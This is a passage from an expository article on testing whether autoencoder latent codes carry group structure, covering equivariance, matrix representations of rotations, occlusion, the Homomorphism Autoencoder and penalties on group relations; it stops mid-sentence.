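# Whether autoencoder latent spaces encode interpretable algebraic structure, and how such structure is tested

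## Autoencoders, groups and matrices

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the data from that list. Researchers use autoencoders to shrink data, spot unusual items and look for the few factors along which a large collection varies. Some of those factors follow algebraic rules. For example, two quarter turns of a picture make a half turn, and four leave it unchanged. The compressed numbers may follow the same rules, so that multiplying them by a matrix has the effect of turning the picture. Testing this requires some machine learning and some group theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with operations that can be combined and undone.

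### Encoder, decoder and latent code

The encoder $E$ takes an input $x$, say an image with $n$ pixels, and produces a vector $z = E(x)$ of $k$ numbers. This vector is the latent code of the input, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. The decoder $D$ takes a latent code and produces a reconstruction $D(z)$ with as many numbers as the original. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to lower the reconstruction loss, most often the squared difference between input and output, averaged over $M$ training examples:

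$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert^2$$

The formula uses no labels because the input data are also the target. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, credits Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with introducing the idea in 1986.

If $k$ equals $n$, the encoder and decoder can both copy their input and reach zero loss without compressing anything. *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of MIT course notes, gives this as the reason designers usually make $k$ much smaller than $n$, a bottleneck that rules out copying. Michelucci tried several values of $k$ on a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels and so a list of 784 numbers. With latent codes of 8 numbers, the network made some mistakes, such as reconstructing a 4 as a 9. With 16 numbers, almost every reconstructed digit was legible, and 64 numbers gave much better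 pictures.

The numbers in the code for a handwritten digit could compactly describe which digit it is, how far it leans and how thick the stroke is. The MIT notes give this example and add that training is not guaranteed to find such a description. To check what a network has learned, one can raise or lower a single number in the code and see how the decoded image changes.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent codes, typically a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior, normally the standard Gaussian.

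### The four quarter turns

One can leave a square image of a handwritten 4 unchanged ($e$) or rotate it anticlockwise by 90 degrees ($r$), 180 degrees ($r^2$) or 270 degrees ($r^3$). These four operations form a group, written $C_4$. A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining any two of them, where the result is also in the set. The result of combining a longer chain must not depend on how it is bracketed, one operation must change nothing, and each operation must have an operation in the set that undoes it. In $C_4$ the exponents add and four counts as zero, so $r^3$ followed by $r^2$ is $r^5 = r$, and $r^3$ undoes $r$.

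Quarter turns can be combined in any order with the same result, but in many groups the order matters. *Group-Convolutional Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) opens with the example of the full symmetry group of the square, which adds four mirror reflections to $C_4$. In this group, a reflection followed by a quarter turn generally differs from the same turn followed by the reflection.

So far $C_4$ is only four symbols and a rule for combining them. A group action specifies what each group element does to each member of some set. The element $e$ must leave every member where it is, and acting with $h$ and then with $g$ must have the same result as acting once with the combined element $gh$. One group can act on many sets. For example, $C_4$ acts both on images and on the positions of their pixels. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth,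 2026) works through the action on pixel positions. On a grid with an even number of pixels per side, each pixel moves through a cycle of four positions, so the 784 pixels of a digit image form 196 such cycles.

Each ring is an orbit, the set of everything the group's operations can turn one item into. Most images have an orbit of four under $C_4$, since their four rotated versions all look different. A centred vertical bar has an orbit of two, because a half turn leaves it unchanged, and a cross with equal arms has an orbit of one.

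A quarter turn only rearranges an image's 784 pixel values, so a 784-by-784 matrix of zeros and ones can perform it. The same turn need not act as a matrix on a 16-number code from a nonlinear encoder. Some operations, such as turning a solid object in front of a camera, have no matrix even at the pixel level, because the new image shows surfaces that the previous one did not contain. Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Homomorphism Autoencoder* that many relevant transformations take matrix form only in a well-chosen latent space, and that a network usually has to learn the nonlinear map to that space.

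### From operations to matrices

A homomorphism is a map between groups that sends compositions to compositions: $\varphi(gh) = \varphi(g)\varphi(h)$. For instance, a map can send the quarter turn $r$ to $-1$, with numbers combined by multiplication. Then $r^2$ has to go to $(-1)(-1) = 1$, $r^3$ to $-1$ and $e$ to $1$. This map is a homomorphism, although it sends a quarter turn and a three-quarter turn to the same number. A map that sends both $r$ and $r^2$ to $-1$ is not a homomorphism, because $\varphi(r)\varphi(r)$ would be $1$ while $\varphi(r^2)$ would be $-1$.

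When the values of a homomorphism are invertible matrices, it is a group representation, and matrix multiplication then does the work of composition. For $C_4$ the most familiar choice comes from the matrix that turns the plane through an angle $a$:

$$R(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a & -\sin a \\ \sin a & \cos a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R(90) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the quarter turn by itself gives

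$$R(90)\,R(90) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = R(180)$$

and squaring that result gives $R(90)^4 = (-I)(-I) = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone. The four matrices $I$, $R(90)$, $R(180)$ and $R(270)$ thus multiply exactly as $e$, $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$ combine.

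Other matrices also form a group representation of $C_4$, including the 784-by-784 pixel shuffles and the single numbers $1, -1, 1, -1$. The trivial representation, which assigns the identity matrix to all four operations, also satisfies the definition but carries no information about turning.

Nothing above depends on stopping at multiples of 90 degrees. For any two angles,

$$R(a)R(b) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a\cos b - \sin a \sin b & -(\sin a\cos b + \cos a \sin b) \\ \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b & \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b \end{pmatrix} = R(a+b)$$

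by the addition formulas for sine and cosine, and $R(-a)$ undoes $R(a)$. All plane rotations together form a continuous group, $SO(2)$. Inside it sit $C_4$ and its relatives $C_n$, the rotations through multiples of $360/n$ degrees, which *Equivariant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines by this same rule of adding angles. The orbit of an image also becomes continuous: *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) pictures a handwritten 4 at every angle, which traces a closed loop through the space of possible images. Real pixel grids spoil this slightly. A quarter turn moves pixels exactly onto pixels, but a turn of 30 degrees requires interpolation, so two such turns match one turn of 60 degrees only approximately, before any network comes into it.

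$R(a)$ can rotate a plane in the latent space that differs from the plane of the picture, so it can also represent a translation in the image. Keurti and colleagues consider a shape that slides across an image and re-enters on the opposite side when it leaves. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be its horizontal position. If the latent code contains the pair $(\cos 2\pi w, \sin 2\pi w)$, then sliding the shape by a quarter of the image's width multiplies the pair by $R(90)$.

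### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

Suppose an autoencoder has this structure: some matrix $M$ takes the code of each image to the code of the same image after a quarter turn. Now let $\tau$ be any invertible map of the latent space to itself. Replace the encoder by $E' = \tau \circ E$, which relabels every code, and the decoder by $D' = D \circ \tau^{-1}$, which undoes the relabelling before decoding. Then

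$$D'(E'(x)) = D(\tau^{-1}(\tau(E(x)))) = D(E(x))$$

for every input. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the loss. The matrix $M$, however, has given way to $\tau \circ M \circ \tau^{-1}$, a substitution that appears in general form in a proof in *Beyond Task Success* (2026).

If $\tau$ is itself a matrix $T$, little changes, since $TMT^{-1}$ is again a matrix and products still combine correctly. A curved relabelling does more damage. Take two-number codes $(u, v)$ with $M = R(90)$, and let $\tau(u,v) = (u,\, v + u^2)$. In the new coordinates $(p, q)$ the quarter turn becomes

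$$(p, q) \mapsto \left(p^2 - q,\;\; p + (p^2 - q)^2\right)$$

and no matrix does this across the plane. Applying it four times still returns every code to its starting point, because each $\tau^{-1}$ cancels the $\tau$ before it. So the relabelling preserves the way the operations combine and destroys their expression as matrices. Some map on codes that matches the quarter turn is easy to come by anyway: with perfect reconstruction, one can decode, turn the image and encode again. It is the simple form of the map that reconstruction leaves open.

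In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) observed this ambiguity when they repeatedly trained the same kind of model from scratch on gene-activity data from cells. Similar clusters of cells appeared each time, but the clusters' arrangement relative to one another and the distances between codes varied. The researchers also proved that some quantities stay the same under relabelling, including the length of a path in latent space when it is measured on the decoded outputs. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the decoder is smooth and never gives two codes the same output.

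Extra terms in the loss reduce the freedom to relabel the latent space but don't remove it. For a variational autoencoder, *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) proves that any relabelling that preserves the prior leaves both the reconstruction term and the KL divergence unchanged. In two dimensions, a swirl that turns each circle about the origin by an angle depending on its radius preserves a standard Gaussian. It leaves rotations about the origin unchanged but turns a reflection into a map that no matrix can represent. A swirl would also distort the simple Gaussians that most encoders output. Signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs, avoid this distortion, and *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) shows that they leave both loss terms unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation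 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider a linear decoder, for which any invertible mixing of the latent coordinates leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Adding a penalty that favours codes with few active coordinates also restricts the allowed mixings to signed permutations.

The argument applies only to the loss. A particular network may be unable to compute a particular relabelling, as *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* cautions about networks with shared parameters. The architecture and the training procedure could therefore still favour orderly codes, but a low reconstruction error is not evidence that they have done so.

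### Reading, acting and combining

"The latent space encodes rotation" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Encoding a property may mean that one can read it from the code. Suppose one coordinate holds 0, 1, 2 or 3, the number of quarter turns an image has undergone. A probe, meaning a small model trained on frozen codes, will read the orientation from it without error. Yet no multiplication turns 0 into 1, and adding 1 works only until the count reaches 3, when the next quarter turn has to lead back to 0. Placing the four orientations at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ makes them just as readable, and the matrix $R(90)$ now carries each to the next. Yao and colleagues give a more general reason to distinguish reading a property from a code from acting on the code. A probe's weights and a shift applied to a code are lists of numbers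 of the same length, but they change differently when the coordinates are relabelled. If a relabelling doubles one coordinate, the shift along it must also double, while the probe's weight on it must halve.

A stronger claim is that an operation on the data has a matching latent operator, a map on latent codes (usually a matrix) that reproduces the operation's effect. The same matrix must work for every image, because the claim is trivial for a single image, where some matrix always maps one nonzero vector to another.

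The third claim is that the latent operators combine as the operations do, so that the matrix for a quarter turn, squared, equals the matrix for a half turn. This would follow automatically if the matches were exact and the codes spanned the latent space, but fitted matrices are only approximate. If training yields $R(89)$ instead of $R(90)$, one application misplaces a code by less than 2 per cent of its length, which is easy to overlook. Four applications fall 4 degrees short of a full turn, and after ninety the error is a quarter turn. Matrices can also combine correctly without matching the operations. For example, identity matrices for all four operations combine exactly, but they match the turning of an image only if its code does not change when the image turns.

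## What equivariance to a named operation requires

Equivariance is the standard term for an exact match between operations on the data and latent operators. Let $f$ be the map that produces the codes, usually the encoder $E$, and let $G$ be a group that acts on the inputs. Then $f$ is equivariant if every $g$ in $G$ has a latent operator $\rho(g)$ such that

$$f(gx) = \rho(g)\,f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

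Equivariance can be drawn as a square, with the image $x$ at the top left, the transformed image $gx$ at the top right, and their codes directly below them. One can get from $x$ to the bottom right corner by transforming the image and then encoding it, or by encoding it and then applying $\rho(g)$. The square commutes if both routes end at the same code for every image $x$.

Invariance is the special case in which $\rho(g)$ is the identity for every $g$, so that $f(gx) = f(x)$ (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, 2026). For example, a code that records only the total ink in an image is invariant to quarter turns.

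*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) gives an example that involves no learning. The histogram of oriented gradients is a hand-designed code that divides an image into cells and counts the edge directions in each. Mirroring the image left to right swaps the cells and, within each cell, swaps the counts for mirrored directions. The same permutation matrix therefore maps the code of any image to the code of its mirror image. For quarter turns the match is only approximate, because most implementations sort the directions into nine bins and a quarter turn does not map these bins onto one another.

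### Naming the operation first

A named operation is specified, in the world or on the data, before anyone looks at the latent space. Examples are turning an image by 90 degrees and moving an object one square to the left. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from a set of world states on which the group acts. One map takes each world state to an observation, a second takes each observation to a code, and $f$ applies the first map and then the second. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues, 2020), the named operations are an agent's actions. Encoding the state that an action leads to must give the same result as applying the action's latent counterpart to the current code.

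The image operation should be named before searching the latent space, because an operation can always be constructed from the latent space afterwards. Suppose that encoding a decoded image always recovers the code, so that $E(D(z)) = z$ for every $z$. Rotating any two latent coordinates by $R(90)$ then defines an operation on decoded images, which encodes the image, rotates those coordinates and decodes the result. The encoder is exactly equivariant to this operation, and four applications return every decoded image to its starting point. *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations* (Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher, 2024) proves the general version, in which any group action on such a latent space induces one on the decoder's outputs. The induced operation may have no recognizable meaning. For example, it might turn a 4 into a thick 9 and then into a slanted 2. A search for latent matrices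 that satisfy a group's relations will therefore succeed whatever the network has learned. Equivariance to quarter turns of the image is worth testing because a network can fail to have it.

### When a latent operator exists

An encoder may give two different inputs the same code, and a latent operator then has only that one code to work from. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, states the resulting condition. A latent operator for $g$ exists if and only if

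$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(gx_1) = f(gx_2).$$

For $\rho(g)$ to exist, two inputs that share a code must still share a code after the operation. This condition is necessary because, if the codes of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, then $f(gx_1) = \rho(g)f(x_1) = \rho(g)f(x_2) = f(gx_2)$. It is sufficient because we can define $\rho(g)$ on a code by taking any input with that code, transforming the input and encoding the result. The condition guarantees that every such input gives the same result. This definition leaves $\rho(g)$ undefined on vectors that are not the code of any input, but Higgins and colleagues point out that those vectors don't matter.

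Sun gives a simple example of how equivariance can fail. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x = (u, v)$. The encoder keeps $u$ and discards $v$, and the operation swaps the two. A probe can read $u$ from the code without error. But the inputs $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -2)$ both have the code 1, and after the swap their codes are 5 and $-2$, so no function of the code, linear or nonlinear, can give the correct new code for both inputs.

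A common image filter fails in the same way. The horizontal Sobel filter responds to left-to-right changes in brightness and loses much of the information about top-to-bottom changes. Schlesinger and colleagues ran all 65,536 two-tone images of 4 by 4 pixels through it. They then calculated how far the coarsened outputs for an image and its rotated copy determine each other, with 1 meaning completely. A half turn scored 1, because a half turn of the image only rotates the output and flips its sign. A quarter turn scored 0.195. The Laplacian filter, which treats the four directions alike, scored 1 for every turn. A score of 1 shows that some map connects the two sets of outputs, but not that the map follows any particular rule.

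A latent operator can exist even when the encoder discards information. For the encoder that outputs $u$, the operation $(u, v) \mapsto (u, u+v)$ changes only the discarded number, so the identity serves as the latent operator. The operation $(u, v) \mapsto (u+v, v)$ adds the discarded number to the retained one, so no latent operator exists. Sun proves that for linear encoders and linear operations, this inflow of discarded information into the code is the only obstacle. A latent matrix exists exactly when the operation takes every input with code zero to an input with code zero. In 32 trained linear settings, the performance of the best latent matrix had a correlation of $-0.97$ with the relative size of the inflow, and of only $0.50$ with the effective number of dimensions that the encoder retained.

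The condition also depends on which inputs occur. If every input has $v = -u$, then $u$ determines the whole input, and multiplying the code by $-1$ performs the swap.

Sun tested the condition on four pretrained vision networks without fitting any operator. Sun took pairs of inputs for which a fixed readout of the network gave nearly the same output, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of random pairs would meet it. Between 25 and 46 per cent of these pairs still met the threshold after a rotation of hue, and 58 to 82 per cent did after blurring by simulated heat flow. Sun concludes that a latent operator exists approximately, and that the result is stronger for blurring because blurring merges inputs instead of moving them around. The shortfall from 100 per cent is hard to interpret because the outputs only nearly agreed before the transformation, so an exact latent operator that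 magnified small differences would also push some pairs over the threshold.

### Exact operators compose

Once exact latent operators exist for all of $G$, it takes one line to prove that they compose correctly. For any $g$ and $h$ in $G$ and any input $x$,

$$\rho(g)\rho(h)f(x) = \rho(g)f(hx) = f(ghx) = \rho(gh)f(x).$$

Each step applies the definition of equivariance, first to $x$ under $h$, then to $hx$ under $g$, and finally to $x$ under the combined operation $gh$. In the same way, $\rho(e)$ leaves every code unchanged and $\rho(g^{-1})$ undoes $\rho(g)$. Exact latent operators must therefore compose. Sun concludes that a composition test on a network measures only the errors of the fitted operators and does not test the group law itself.

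If the latent operators are matrices, the proof shows that $\rho(g)\rho(h)$ and $\rho(gh)$ agree on every code. The two matrices are therefore equal if the codes span the latent space. Otherwise they can differ on vectors outside the span of the codes. For example, if the third coordinate of every code is zero, the matrix for a quarter turn could double that coordinate. Its fourth power would then multiply the coordinate by 16 instead of leaving it unchanged, but would still map every code to itself.

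With approximate operators, each step of the proof introduces an error. Suppose that $\rho(g)f(x)$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $f(gx)$ for every $g$ and $x$, and that no $\rho(g)$ stretches distances by more than a factor $L$. Then $\rho(g)\rho(h)f(x)$ lies within $L\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ of $f(ghx)$, because $\rho(g)$ stretches the error from the first step and adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$. After $n$ steps the bound is $\varepsilon(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1})$. This equals $n\varepsilon$ if the latent operators are rotations, for which $L = 1$, and it grows exponentially with $n$ if $L$ is greater than 1.

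### An operator need not be a matrix

The existence condition guarantees a map on codes, but the map may be nonlinear. Sun considers the code $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta)$ for an angle $\theta$. Different angles have different codes, so every rotation has an exact latent operator. A rotation by $a$, however, changes the third coordinate to

$$\cos(2\theta + 2a) = \cos 2a \cos 2\theta - \sin 2a \sin 2\theta,$$

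and $\sin 2\theta$ is not a weighted sum of the three coordinates. If one adds $\sin 2\theta$ to the code as a fourth coordinate, the problem disappears: $R(a)$ moves the first pair and $R(2a)$ moves the second.

The original three coordinates are enough for quarter turns. When $a$ is 90 degrees, $\sin 2a$ is zero and the third coordinate only changes sign. The same code therefore has a matrix for every quarter turn but not for an eighth of a turn, so whether the required matrices exist depends on which group one names.

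Squared quantities, which occur in many networks, cause a similar problem. If a matrix mixes two coordinates $v_1$ and $v_2$, the square of the mixture contains the product $v_1v_2$, which is not a weighted sum of $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$. Schlesinger and colleagues built a code with squared terms from the output of the Laplacian filter. The codes of original and rotated images still determined each other completely, but the best linear maps between them left residuals of about 0.7 (a perfect fit would leave 0). Someone who tried only linear maps would have concluded that the code was not equivariant.

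### Equivariant codes that lose the operation

A constant encoder, which gives every input the same code $c$, passes every test so far even though the code contains no information about the input. Inputs that share a code still share one after any operation, the identity serves as the latent operator for every $g$, and composing identities gives the identity.

This is a practical problem for training, because a loss that only rewards agreement between the two routes around the square is zero for a constant encoder. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks that learn by matching different views of an image, and van der Pol and colleagues describe the same trivial solution for an agent's states. Choosing the latent operators in advance helps somewhat. An invariant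 code then has zero loss only if the chosen operator leaves it unchanged, as *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes. For $R(90)$ this rules out every constant code except $c = 0$, which every matrix leaves unchanged. A reconstruction loss rules out $c = 0$ too, because a decoder with a constant input produces the same image every time.

A partial loss of information is harder to notice. The code $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$ holds only the second harmonic of an angle, which completes two cycles in one full turn. A rotation by $a$ multiplies this code by $R(2a)$, so exact matrices exist and compose correctly. But a half turn multiplies it by $R(360)$, the identity, so the angles 0 and 180 degrees both have the code $(1, 0)$ and no later computation can distinguish them. The existence condition still holds because two angles 180 degrees apart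 remain so after any rotation. For rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the matrices are $I, -I, I, -I$, the same pattern as the homomorphism that sends a quarter turn to $-1$.

How much information this loses depends on the images. The stabiliser of a plain bar, the set of operations that leave it unchanged, includes the half turn, so the second harmonic contains all the information about the bar's orientation. For a handwritten 4, the second harmonic leaves out which way up the digit is. Sun gives a similar example from colour, where every rotation of hue leaves grey unchanged because grey has no hue.

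Sun argues that a claim of equivariance is informative only if it specifies which operations the codes can distinguish. The operations that leave every code unchanged form the kernel of the latent action. For a constant encoder, the kernel is the whole group, and for the second harmonic, it consists of the half turn and the identity.

### A digit behind a block

Many operations act on something that an image shows only in part, such as a solid object turning in front of a camera. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, conclude that no group action on images can match such movements. The existence condition explains why if we treat the camera as the encoder. Two objects that differ only on their far side give the same image at first, but different images after they turn around.

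Jin and colleagues reproduce the problem in a two-dimensional image. A handwritten digit rotates while a fixed white block hides part of it at some angles. The rotations act as a group on the digit $d$, and on the pair of digit and block by the rule $g(d, b) = (gd, b)$, but they do not act on the image. Suppose the block hides the top bar of a 7, so that the image is identical to one of a 1 behind the same block. Any encoder of a single image must then give both the same code. After a quarter turn the bar is visible and the images differ, so the existence condition fails for all such encoders, regardless of network size or training time.

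A single image still narrows down the possible digits and makes some more likely than others. If error is measured by squared distance, the best prediction of the code after the turn is the average over these possibilities. Sun shows that the spread around this average is a lower limit on the error of any latent operator, and that restricting the operators to matrices can only increase the error. Knowing what digits look like reduces the spread, because most combinations of strokes never occur. Cohen and Welling suggest learning a probability distribution over scenes and using it to infer the scene behind an image.

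The model of Jin and colleagues does something similar without an explicit distribution. Its latent code has a varying part and an invariant part, $z = (z_v, z_i)$, and the group acts only on the first: $gz = (gz_v, z_i)$. For rotations in the plane, the model divides $z_v$ into pairs of numbers and multiplies each pair by $R(a)$, so the latent operators compose exactly by construction. Training uses pairs of images and the true rotation between them. The network encodes the first image, rotates $z_v$, decodes the result and compares it with the second image, then does the same in the opposite direction. A stroke that the block hides in one image is often visible in the other. The network can therefore predict the second image well only if the code of the first includes a good estimate of the hidden stroke, based only on the visible strokes and the training digits.

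Such a code can contain more than its decoded image shows. Jin and colleagues define a decoder as consistent with a group action if any two codes that decode to the same image still do so after the group acts on both. This is Sun's existence condition with the decoder in place of the encoder. They prove that a consistent decoder induces a group action on its output images. An accurate decoder for blocked digits must be inconsistent. If we rotate the codes of a fully visible 7 and a fully visible 1 until the block would hide the bar of the 7, the two codes should decode to the same image, but after a further quarter turn they should decode to different images.

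In the experiment, four fifths of the digit images had a white square of 7 by 7 pixels at a random position, which was the same in both images of a pair. Jin and colleagues scored the predicted images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. Their model scored 26.1 decibels on rotated digits without squares and 23.6 with them. An earlier model by Winter and colleagues, which assumes that the group acts on the whole image, fell from 22.0 to 14.1 and sometimes turned the square along with the digit. When Jin and colleagues combined the varying part of one image's code with the invariant part of another's, the decoder drew the first digit with the second square, although training had included no such combinations. These results support the division into two parts, but they are weaker evidence about the hidden strokes, because the scores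 are averages over whole images, including those in which the square covers none of the digit.

Additional observations can replace guesses about what is hidden. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict video from a camera that sees only part of its surroundings, where a change such as a car approaching from behind can be hidden. Their network carries a memory from frame to frame and shifts the memory's contents to follow the camera's known motion and the inferred motion of objects. The code then depends on the whole history of frames, so two worlds that look the same now can have different codes. Higgins and colleagues mention another remedy, active sensing, in which the observer moves to see what was hidden. Once trained, the model of Jin and colleagues works from one image at a time, but its training requires the true rotation between the images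 in each pair, which many datasets do not record.

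## Training an autoencoder so that operations act as matrices

Jin and colleagues chose their matrices in advance and supplied the true angle between the two images in each pair, so training only had to find codes that those matrices transform correctly. The Homomorphism Autoencoder of Keurti and colleagues also learns the matrices. It needs a signal for each operation, but no information about the group, such as how its operations combine.

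### A matrix for every action signal

Keurti and colleagues consider an agent that acts on its surroundings and observes the result. A training example is a short sequence of an image $x_1$, an action $g_1$, the resulting image $x_2$, another action $g_2$ and the resulting image $x_3$. The model also receives a signal for each action, like the copy of a motor command sent to an animal's sensory areas. Different actions give different signals, but the numbers in a signal need not resemble an angle or a distance. In one experiment, a network with fixed random weights turned each action into a list of 50 numbers.

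Another network, which learns together with the encoder and decoder, turns the signal for $g$ into a square matrix $A(g)$. The latent operator is the exponential of this matrix:

$$\rho(g) = \exp(A(g)) = I + A(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}A(g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A(g)^3 + \dots$$

The exponential guarantees an inverse, because $\exp(A)\exp(-A) = I$ for every square matrix $A$. Plane rotations are the standard example. With the angle $a$ in radians,

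$$\exp\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -a \\ a & 0 \end{pmatrix} = R(a).$$

This construction does not guarantee that the operators compose correctly. If the network assigned a rotation by $a$ the matrix $R(a^2)$ instead of $R(a)$, every operator would still be invertible, but $R(a^2)R(b^2)$ would equal $R(a^2 + b^2)$ rather than $R((a+b)^2)$, the matrix assigned to a rotation by $a+b$. Training must therefore make the operators compose correctly and make the operation that does nothing correspond to the identity matrix, for example by making $A(g) = 0$ for that operation's signal.

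The exponential always has a positive determinant, so it also can't produce every matrix. For example, it can't produce a matrix that flips one coordinate and keeps the rest. Keurti and colleagues justify using it for connected compact groups, such as the rotations of the plane or of space, in which every element is an exponential.

### Why prediction needs reconstruction

The loss for a two-step path has a prediction part, which compares codes,

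$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert E(x_2) - \rho(g_1)E(x_1)\rVert^2 + \lVert E(x_3) - \rho(g_2)\rho(g_1)E(x_1)\rVert^2,$$

and a reconstruction part, which compares images,

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_1 - D(E(x_1))\rVert^2 + \lVert x_2 - D(\rho(g_1)E(x_1))\rVert^2 + \lVert x_3 - D(\rho(g_2)\rho(g_1)E(x_1))\rVert^2.$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{rec}} + \gamma L_{\text{pred}}$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. Keurti and colleagues replace the squared distance between images with binary cross-entropy, a common error measure for pixel values between 0 and 1.

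One-step prediction, the first term of $L_{\text{pred}}$, has the trivial solution described earlier, in which the encoder is constant and every operator is the identity. Predicting a second step does not remove it, because a product of identities is still the identity. Reconstruction rules out the trivial solution because the decoder can recover every image only if different images have different codes. An action that changes an image then cannot have the identity as its operator.

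Keurti and colleagues prove that if $L_{\text{pred}}$ and $L_{\text{rec}}$ reach their joint minimum, the operators form a nontrivial group representation on the span of the codes. The proof compares two paths from the same image. One applies $g_1$ and then $g_2$, and the other applies the combined action $g_2g_1$ in a single step. Both end at $x_3$, so a prediction loss of zero implies

$$\rho(g_2)\rho(g_1)E(x_1) = E(x_3) = \rho(g_2g_1)E(x_1).$$

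The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The group and the set of world states are compact and smooth, and the group acts by matrices in some coordinates for the world states.
- Each world state produces its own image, which rules out cases like the digit behind a block.
- The starting states include everything the group can turn them into, and each action in a path can be any element of the group.
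- The encoder, the decoder and the map from signals to matrices are continuous.

The theorem does not show that training will reach the minimum.

Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Neural Fourier Transform* that the composition rule holds without two-step prediction if one-step matching is exact and the codes span the latent space. Their argument is essentially the one given earlier for exact operators. When training leaves some error, the second step penalises operators whose errors build up when multiplied. Keurti and colleagues compare their method with other models but not with a one-step version that keeps the reconstruction loss, so their experiments do not show how much the second step contributes.

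### Predicting 128 steps after training on two

The simplest experiment used 64-by-64-pixel images of a white heart that slides horizontally and vertically and re-enters on the opposite side. The latent code had eight numbers. After training, the signal for no movement produced the identity matrix. Horizontal shifts rotated one pair of coordinates, vertical shifts rotated another, and the remaining four coordinates stayed fixed. The loss included a penalty that favours matrices made of separate blocks, so prediction and reconstruction alone might not have produced this separation.

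A harder experiment uses pictures of a three-dimensional model of a rabbit. Each picture shows only one side, but it can still determine the rabbit's orientation because the rabbit is always the same. The 300,000 training paths turned it by at most 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, around each of three axes. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires actions from the whole group. Keurti and colleagues then took the main directions of variation among the learned matrices $A(g)$ and, for each direction $A$, computed $\exp(tA)$ for increasing $t$. The decoded images showed the rabbit turning full circle. For a given $A$, these matrices compose automatically, because $\exp(sA)\exp(tA) = \exp((s+t)A)$, but training had to find an $A$ for which $\exp(tA)$ keeps producing codes of real views of the rabbit as $t$ grows.

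Keurti and colleagues also trained on two-step paths and predicted 128 steps ahead on new paths. For the heart, which could now also rotate, they compared the Homomorphism Autoencoder with two other models over 50 random seeds. One was an unstructured network that takes the current code and the action and outputs the next code. The other, by Quessard and colleagues, builds each operator as a product of plane rotations. The paper plots the image error at each step, and the Homomorphism Autoencoder's was clearly lower. Its error also stayed low on 200 test paths of the rabbit, over 20 seeds, while the unstructured network's was higher.

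Some of the Homomorphism Autoencoder's advantage in the heart experiment may come from its additional loss term rather than from its use of matrices. It was trained with a latent prediction loss as well as the reconstruction loss, while the unstructured network had only the reconstruction loss.

### Penalties on a group's defining relations

If the group is known and finite, the loss can include its rules. A few operations, called generators, produce all the others, and a short list of relations between them determines every product. In $C_2$, the group with one operation $a$ besides the identity $e$, the only relation is $a^2 = e$. In *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025) learn a matrix $M$ for $a$ and penalise the mean squared difference between $M^2$ and the identity matrix $I$. For $C_4$, they penalise the difference between $M^4$ and $I$.

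The group $D_3$ contains the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Its generators are a turn $r$ by 120 degrees and a flip $s$, with the relations $r^3 = e$, $s^2 = e$ and $rsrs = e$. The penalty has one term for each:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \lVert M_r^3 - I\rVert^2 + \lVert M_s^2 - I\rVert^2 + \lVert M_rM_sM_rM_s - I\rVert^2,$$

where each term is an average over the entries of the matrix. If all three terms are zero, the matrices are invertible and all 36 products of two group elements are correct. For example, $rsrs = e$ and $s^2 = e$ together give $sr = r^{-1}s$, which lets us move every flip to the right of every turn.

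Identity matrices satisfy every relation of every group, so the penalty needs a task that requires the operators to do something. For an autoencoder, the loss of Ali and colleagues is

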